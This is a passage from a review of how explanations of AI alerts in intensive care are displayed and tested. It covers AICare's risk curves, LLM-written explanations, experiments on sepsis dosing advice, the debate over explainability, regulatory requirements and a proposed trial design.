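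The researchers think the heatmap was popular because it showed the importance scores and the measured values in one view. With the other displays, readers had to combine the scores with values shown elsewhere. This would also explain why the German nurses and doctors did not favor their heatmap, which showed how the importance scores had changed over time but not the patient's values. The hospital staff in the 2026 review also wanted the patient's results next to the explanation.

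Participants saw the displays only briefly, so practice might reduce the errors. Until someone tests this, a simple chart seems the safer first screen, with the heatmap available on request. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) found that heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff preferred a similar arrangement. They favoured SHAP bar charts for a quick look and wanted counterfactuals only when a prediction was doubtful or the stakes were high. They liked the clarity of Anchors but found rules with two conditions too narrow.

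### AICare: a useful curve on a crowded chart

A display can show how the risk has developed instead of explaining one prediction. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested such a display in AICare, a system that predicts death within a year for dialysis patients and premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. AICare updates the risk at each visit, not every few minutes, so the findings apply to the ICU only with caution.

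AICare's main chart shows the patient's risk over time, overlaid with curves for important laboratory values. Larger markers indicate values that contributed more to the prediction. Clicking a variable in a separate list adds its history to the chart. AICare also compares the patient with others and provides a written summary.

Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees rated the usefulness of the four parts from 0 to 100. The risk curve scored highest, at 82.8, followed by the list of risk factors at 81.3, the written summary at 78.1 and the comparison with other patients at 76.6. The curve's lead over the list is negligible, since it would have disappeared if one participant had rated the list 25 points higher. The interviews give better evidence for the curve. A nurse said that seeing the trend was far more valuable than a single score, and a resident said that a drop in haemoglobin on the chart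 quickly made them think of bleeding.

On a standard usability questionnaire, AICare scored only 63.9 out of 100. The mean was 72 at a regional hospital, but 55 and 56 in two departments of a national hospital. Several participants found the main chart messy or overwhelming when it showed several laboratory values at once. The nurse who had praised the trend suggested making the risk curve more prominent.

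Two other features would matter in an ICU. The size of a marker shows how important a value was but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. The network reads a patient's visits in both directions, so the earlier part of the curve will reflect later visits, as a mask fitted to a whole stay does, unless the program calculates each point using only the visits up to that date.

Participants found the work easier with AICare but were no faster. They rated their workload at 41.6 out of 100 with AICare and 47.5 with an ordinary digital summary of the same records. For the 12 people with usable screen recordings, the average time per case was 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without it. The nine senior clinicians inspected points on the curve more often than the three junior ones and tended to take longer with the system than without it. Interactive charts encourage this kind of checking, which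 is valuable during a ward round but may be impossible during an alarm.

### Explanations in sentences

A sentence can contain all five parts of an item and needs no legend: "Staff raised the oxygen share from 40 to 60 percent between midnight and 02:00, which added most to the predicted risk." Language models can write such text for every prediction. But readers cannot read a paragraph as quickly as a short bar chart, and they may not be able to tell whether the text describes the prediction model or only the patient.

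DeepSeek language models wrote AICare's summaries from the prediction model's main findings, with instructions to rely only on that evidence. One obstetrician compared the summaries to a quick consultation note, while a chief physician in nephrology called them boilerplate. Another chief physician noticed that the text listed digestive disease as a factor although the patient's record had a zero for it. She said a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. This error was easy to catch because the value was on the screen. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in the text to the data behind it.

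In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (August 2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues tested whether dividing the writing of explanations into steps would help. They trained boosted trees on 2,353 ICU stays from a small public sample of eICU. The trees predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, with an AUROC of 0.855. A small language model then explained 38 predictions twice, once with a single prompt and once in four steps: interpret the data, apply clinical guidelines, consider possible causes and write the explanation.

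The researchers could compare both versions with SHAP in 14 cases. They measured agreement by dividing the number of factors in both the text and SHAP's top three by the number of different factors across the two lists. If each list has three factors and they share one, the result is 1/5, or 0.2.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with SHAP's top three | 0.171 | 0.077 |
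| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Mentions data specific to the patient | 64.3% | 85.7% |
| Use of specific values (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Use of clinical guidelines (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The four-step text was more specific and referred to guidelines far more often, but it agreed less with SHAP. With so few cases, only the difference in guideline use is clear. The difference in direction, for example, comes from two patients. Automated scoring produced all of these figures, and no clinicians rated the text.

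Agreement was low in both versions because the language model received the patient's data and the predicted risk, but not the SHAP scores. Its explanations of the trees' predictions were therefore guesses, and in half of the single-prompt cases none of its factors were among SHAP's top three. Applying guidelines made the text read more like a doctor's assessment, but the trees did not use those guidelines. The result was more a commentary on the patient than an explanation of the prediction, a risk that Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge for their written explanations.

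Missing data make the problem worse. In the test data, lactate was missing for 81.5 percent of patients, and usable arterial pressure was missing for 84.7 percent. A fluent paragraph can easily omit these gaps, so Zhu and colleagues argue for stating them openly. A safer system would give the language model the attribution scores and measurement times, allow it to mention only those items as reasons for the prediction, and automatically check the finished text against them. Clinical advice could still appear under a separate heading.

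### Alarm load and use during live shifts

Detailed charts should open only on request, because reading time adds up quickly. Suppose a doctor covers 12 patients and the system, like Hyland and colleagues', silences further alarms for a patient for 30 minutes after each one. The doctor could get up to 24 alarms an hour. At ten seconds each, reading the explanations would take four minutes. At two minutes each, about the time AICare's users needed for a whole case, it would take 48 minutes. Such a busy hour would be unusual.

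None of these studies measured how long staff need to find the right variable and time in an explanation while a real alarm is sounding. The German team showed mock-ups with artificial data, Rahman used a desktop prototype, and the intubation study was an online survey. AICare is in use at the participating hospitals, but in the study its users worked on past cases in a quiet office. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a review of research on sepsis, found 64 studies that reported explanations. Most gave an overall ranking of variables, and few connected the explanations to what clinicians did or to their daily workflow.

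We also do not know whether staff notice when an explanation changes between two glances, or whether they mistake an old explanation for a current one. Tiredness, interruptions and a display two metres away could all change which format works best. A simulated shift could test much of this safely. Nurses and doctors would care for several simulated patients, receive true and false alarms, and see one of the displays, chosen at random. After each alarm, the researchers would ask them which variable had changed, when, and whether it had raised or lowered the risk. They would record response times and errors separately for each profession. In a live unit, the system could then log how often staff open an explanation, how long they look at it and whether they still open it after the first few weeks.

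## Do explanations improve decisions at the bedside?

An explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to read without changing the patient's care. Only experiments that measure decisions can show whether explanations help. Some researchers doubt that hospitals should rely on explanations of single predictions.

### The case against relying on explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods can describe how a model behaves in general but cannot justify a single prediction. A heatmap on a chest X-ray marks a region without showing what in that region affected the prediction, so doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for. Explanations of monitoring data have the same problem, since a high score for a pressure reading does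 not show whether its level or its fall mattered. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on careful validation, which means testing the model on new patients, including some at other hospitals.

In *Science* in 2021, Babic and colleagues called the result of explaining a black box after the fact "ersatz understanding". According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they argue that such explanations give people the false impression that they understand the model better. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

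Sceptics can also point out that doctors already prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown what it does. Doctors can't always explain their own decisions either, such as whom to admit to intensive care.

However, validation measures only a model's average performance. If four in five alarms are correct, a nurse still cannot tell from validation whether a particular alarm is false. An explanation might help, for example by tracing the alarm to a pressure reading from a sensor that has slipped, but only if staff notice the problem and act on it.

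### The case for explanation in intensive care

Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) argue both sides of the question in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, published in *Critical Care*. They begin with a survey in which 71 percent of ICU professionals doubted that AI could be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure. Doctors are accountable for what they do, and it is hard to take responsibility for advice they don't understand. An explanation could also help them discuss a decision with the patient's family, and showing the causes of a warning could direct staff to something they can change.

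Their best example concerns the safety of a model that predicted ICU deaths from many variables that nobody had selected beforehand. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The association was real, but the model could go wrong if a hospital changed how it arranged or recorded such visits. In a similar case, models that seemed to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays relied partly on the letter that marks the right side of the image.

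These examples support giving explanations to the people who develop and approve a model, who can use explanations over many patients to look for such faults before installation. Ghassemi and colleagues would not object to that. The examples don't show that a nurse needs an explanation with every alarm. The argument about things staff can change does concern the bedside, but it is the riskiest, because a high score for a variable doesn't show that changing it would help the patient.

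On the other side, Abgrall and colleagues suggest that an unexplained model may be acceptable if it consistently outperforms clinicians and they can confirm its results independently. The second condition is hard to meet for a forecast, because when an alarm at 02:10 predicts circulatory failure within 12 hours, nobody can confirm it at that time. They conclude that explanations are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for trust, and recommend giving clinicians a fact sheet about the model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also answers the critics, but the dispute is partly about what clinicians do with explanations, which researchers can measure.

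### Sepsis treatment with and without reasons

Two experiments tested explanations of the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. It divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 patient states. For each state, it recommends the treatment with the best estimated survival, based on past records.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to choose both doses for a series of patients shown on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers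 could measure how much each kind of information changed the doses from those chosen with the data alone.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors took 83 seconds per patient with the explanation and 79 without it, so they can't have studied it for long. They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do.

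The experiment measured influence on the doctors' decisions, not the quality of those decisions, because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients. The explanation was also weak. It listed the five variables whose values were closest to the average for the patient's assigned state, so an unremarkable sodium level could come first just because it was typical of the group. Some doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense. The list showed no times, although the doctors could see the patient's course in a separate graph.

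*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of advice more closely with fewer people. The researchers asked 24 ICU clinicians, 15 of them senior doctors, to treat four patients while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the second with a recommendation in plain text. For the third patient, they also saw a SHAP chart of five variables, and for the fourth, a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done in the past.

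Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and said it raised their confidence more. But their choices hardly changed. They chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42 percent of cases with every version, compared with 33 percent without its advice. With 24 decisions per version, the difference is ten decisions instead of eight. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The versions were also shown in a fixed order, so the clinicians had more practice by the time they saw the charts.

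Explanations can also add work. Clinicians found the cases harder when they saw the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. One senior doctor had assumed the advice was based on central venous pressure, but the SHAP chart pointed to a change in blood urea. The doctor then spent extra effort guessing where the recommendation came from.

The recordings also showed half of the clinicians accepting parts of the advice and rejecting or postponing others, which agreement rates do not capture. One would give a vasopressor only if fluids had not worked within a couple of hours. Several were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for the model's full four-hour block. The clinicians disagreed with the model partly about timing, which the explanation did not address. The SHAP chart covered a single block, while line charts elsewhere on the screen showed the patient's trends. The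 model uses only the patient's current state, so two patients can receive the same advice even if one is improving and the other is getting worse.

Another limitation of both experiments is that the charts explained why the model had assigned a patient to a state, not why it recommended a particular treatment for that state. One clinician couldn't see why a low blood urea should favour fluids over vasopressors, and the chart didn't explain it. The results are good evidence against lists of this kind, but weaker evidence about explanations that connect the patient's recent course to the advice.

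### Can staff spot a wrong prediction?

Explanations would be most valuable if they helped staff reject bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that had deliberately been given a systematic bias. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

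In a smaller study, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, with AI predictions, and with AI predictions plus heatmaps. The table shows how accuracy changed in both studies, in percentage points.

| Comparison with no AI | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
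| Respiratory failure, biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Brain scans | +5.2 | +6.0 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the heatmaps in every row, but only by about one or two points, while the biased model lowered it by around ten. For the biased model, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have undone much of the damage or none of it, but they did not undo all of it, because participants who saw them were still clearly less accurate with the biased model than without AI.

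Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps showed the biased model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The researchers had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions. A faithful explanation that exposes a fault may therefore achieve little if readers are not looking for one. Training might help. The participants also worked through a web survey and may have paid less attention than they would on a ward. The explanations again had no time dimension, since each described a single image.

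ICU doctors in a simulated ward rejected unsafe advice much more often than safe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated a mannequin as a patient with sepsis, using a monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe dose recommendations, all invented by the researchers. The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, the figure for unsafe recommendations was 92 percent.

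The explanations probably did little to cause this. The screen offered four kinds, including the five most important variables and the predicted change in short-term mortality. The researchers tracked the gaze of 19 doctors, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37 percent more often than at safe ones. But the doctors didn't look more often at the explanations, monitor or chart when a recommendation was unsafe. The unsafe doses were extreme, so a doctor could recognise them without knowing the reasons for them. A false warning of circulatory failure is harder to recognise, because a risk of 60 percent isn't obviously wrong. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show what difference they made.

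### Explanations in words

Fluent text might persuade people more than a chart. Hur and colleagues (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, compared recommendations given alone, with a SHAP plot, and with a SHAP plot plus an explanation in clinical language. Doctors moved their decisions furthest towards the advice when they saw the clinical language, and least when they saw only the recommendation. This differs from what Nagendran and colleagues found, perhaps because the wording made the reasons easier to use. But following advice more closely improves decisions only when the advice is good. SHAP plots of this kind list variables but not when they changed, so the result does not show whether adding timing would help.

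In a *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026, primary care doctors and lay people judged photographs of skin conditions with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone lowered the lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 percent, and adding an explanation written by a language model lowered it by 21.1 percent. Doctors were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 percent with the explanations and by 25.8 percent with the prediction alone, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

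The explanations did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. That could matter in an ICU at night, when a junior doctor has to decide whether to wake a senior colleague. Most of the other experiments would have missed this benefit because they measured confidence separately from accuracy or not at all.

Many developers do not test whether their explanations improve decisions. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to combine SHAP scores, patient notes and medical knowledge into an explanation of a predicted death from heart failure. The text scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP-based explanations. These measures do not test whether a doctor would treat the patient better. The prediction model receives summaries of the first 24 hours, such as the lowest blood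 oxygen, so its SHAP scores cannot show when the oxygen fell. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* compared displays with a time axis, but it measured preference and understanding, not treatment decisions.

The experiments that separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice did not test any explanation that showed when the important changes happened. Their mostly disappointing results therefore don't settle whether such explanations would help. A list of five variables gives doctors little they can't already see in the patient's data, whereas a display that highlights a slow fall in pressure since midnight might direct them to something they had missed. However, an ordinary trend chart might do the same without any attribution method.

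### Warning systems already in use

Trials of live systems suggest that alerts can improve care. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in a Thai hospital in which 68.4 percent of patients received antibiotics within an hour with a real-time sepsis alert, compared with 60.1 percent without it. In another randomised study, of 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist shortened the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the flag and how much from the pharmacist, and neither study isolates the effect of explaining an alert.

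Studies of cardiac arrest on general wards have the same gap. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 admissions triggered an alert over one year. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06 percent of cases where staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours and in 2.07 percent of the others, or roughly 15 and 31 arrests. But the hospital did not assign patients to these groups at random. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would probably have been counted among the others, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

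*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that introduced the DeepCARS warning system at different times. Its introduction was associated with 21 percent fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15 percent fewer deaths in hospital. This comparison avoids grouping patients by how staff responded, but other improvements in care during the same period could have contributed to these reductions.

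A more rigorous trial, VITAL-MD, is planned. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, in October. In its stepped-wedge design, groups of patients switch from usual care to the warning system at different times, in random order. This can show whether the system as a whole works, but to test whether the explanations help, some groups would have to receive the same alerts without them.

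Zhongshan Hospital came closer to this comparison, though for insulin doses rather than warnings. Since December 2022, it has used a model that recommends doses and explains them in real time. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a separate test in which eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without AI, with the model's recommended dose, and with both the dose and an explanation. Any improvement in their decisions, as judged against an expert panel, was slight and not significant. No published trial of an ICU or ward warning system appears to have made the same comparison during live care.

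### What regulators ask

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Good explanations might help meet this condition, but the exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". In its 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. A model that reads blood pressure from a monitor every five minutes would therefore probably count as a device, however good its explanations were. Both conditions are in the statute, so the FDA can interpret them in guidance but cannot remove them.

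Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act also requires that users receive relevant documentation, but Abgrall and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify a level of explainability or require particular explanation methods. The EU's data protection law also requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions that affect them, but experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

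Neither set of rules clearly requires each alarm to come with a score for every reading behind it. A developer could probably meet much of the European duty with clear instructions, known limits and evidence of performance, which is close to what the sceptics recommend. The rules don't require proof that an explanation improves decisions, so a hospital can't assume that an approved display has been shown to do so.

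### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would give every patient the same alerts from the same validated model and vary only what staff see with them. ICUs would rotate through four displays in random order:

1. The alert and the predicted risk.
2. The same, with trend charts of a fixed set of vital signs and laboratory values.
3. The alert with the five most important variables, without times.
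4. The alert with the same five variables, their trends, and marks showing when each one raised or lowered the risk.

Comparing the fourth display with the third would show whether timing helps, and comparing it with the second would show whether the attributions add anything to ordinary charts. Whole units should switch displays together, because nurses would carry what they learned from one display over to the next patient.

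Deaths or cardiac arrests would be poor main outcomes, because a change of display is likely to have only a small effect on them. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, comparing two displays with outcome rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ takes about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients per display. If better explanations reduced cardiac arrests after an alert from 1.0 to 0.8 percent, $n$ would be about 35,000. The ward study with 2,906 alerts in a year would have needed 12 years to collect that many for a single display.

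The share of alerts that receive an appropriate response within 30 minutes is a more practical outcome. To detect a rise from 60 to 65 percent, the trial would need about 1,470 alerts per display if the alerts were independent. Alerts from the same unit resemble each other, which could roughly double the number to 2,900 per display, or 58 units with 50 alerts each.

Independent clinicians would judge afterwards whether each alert was justified and whether the response was appropriate, without knowing which display staff had seen. An appropriate response might be to examine the patient and start treatment after a true alert, or to check the patient and avoid unnecessary drugs after a false one. The trial should report results for true and false alerts separately, because an explanation that simply makes every alert more convincing would improve responses to true alerts but worsen responses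 to false ones.

Researchers can't ethically show staff deliberately false predictions about real patients, so they would have to test over-reliance in a simulated ICU. Some simulated alarms should come from a slipped pressure sensor or another fault that a faithful explanation would reveal. If staff catch more of these faults with the fourth display and respond better to correct alerts, hospitals would have good reason to show timed explanations. If the trend charts do just as well, hospitals could show those and leave the attributions to the engineers who check the model.
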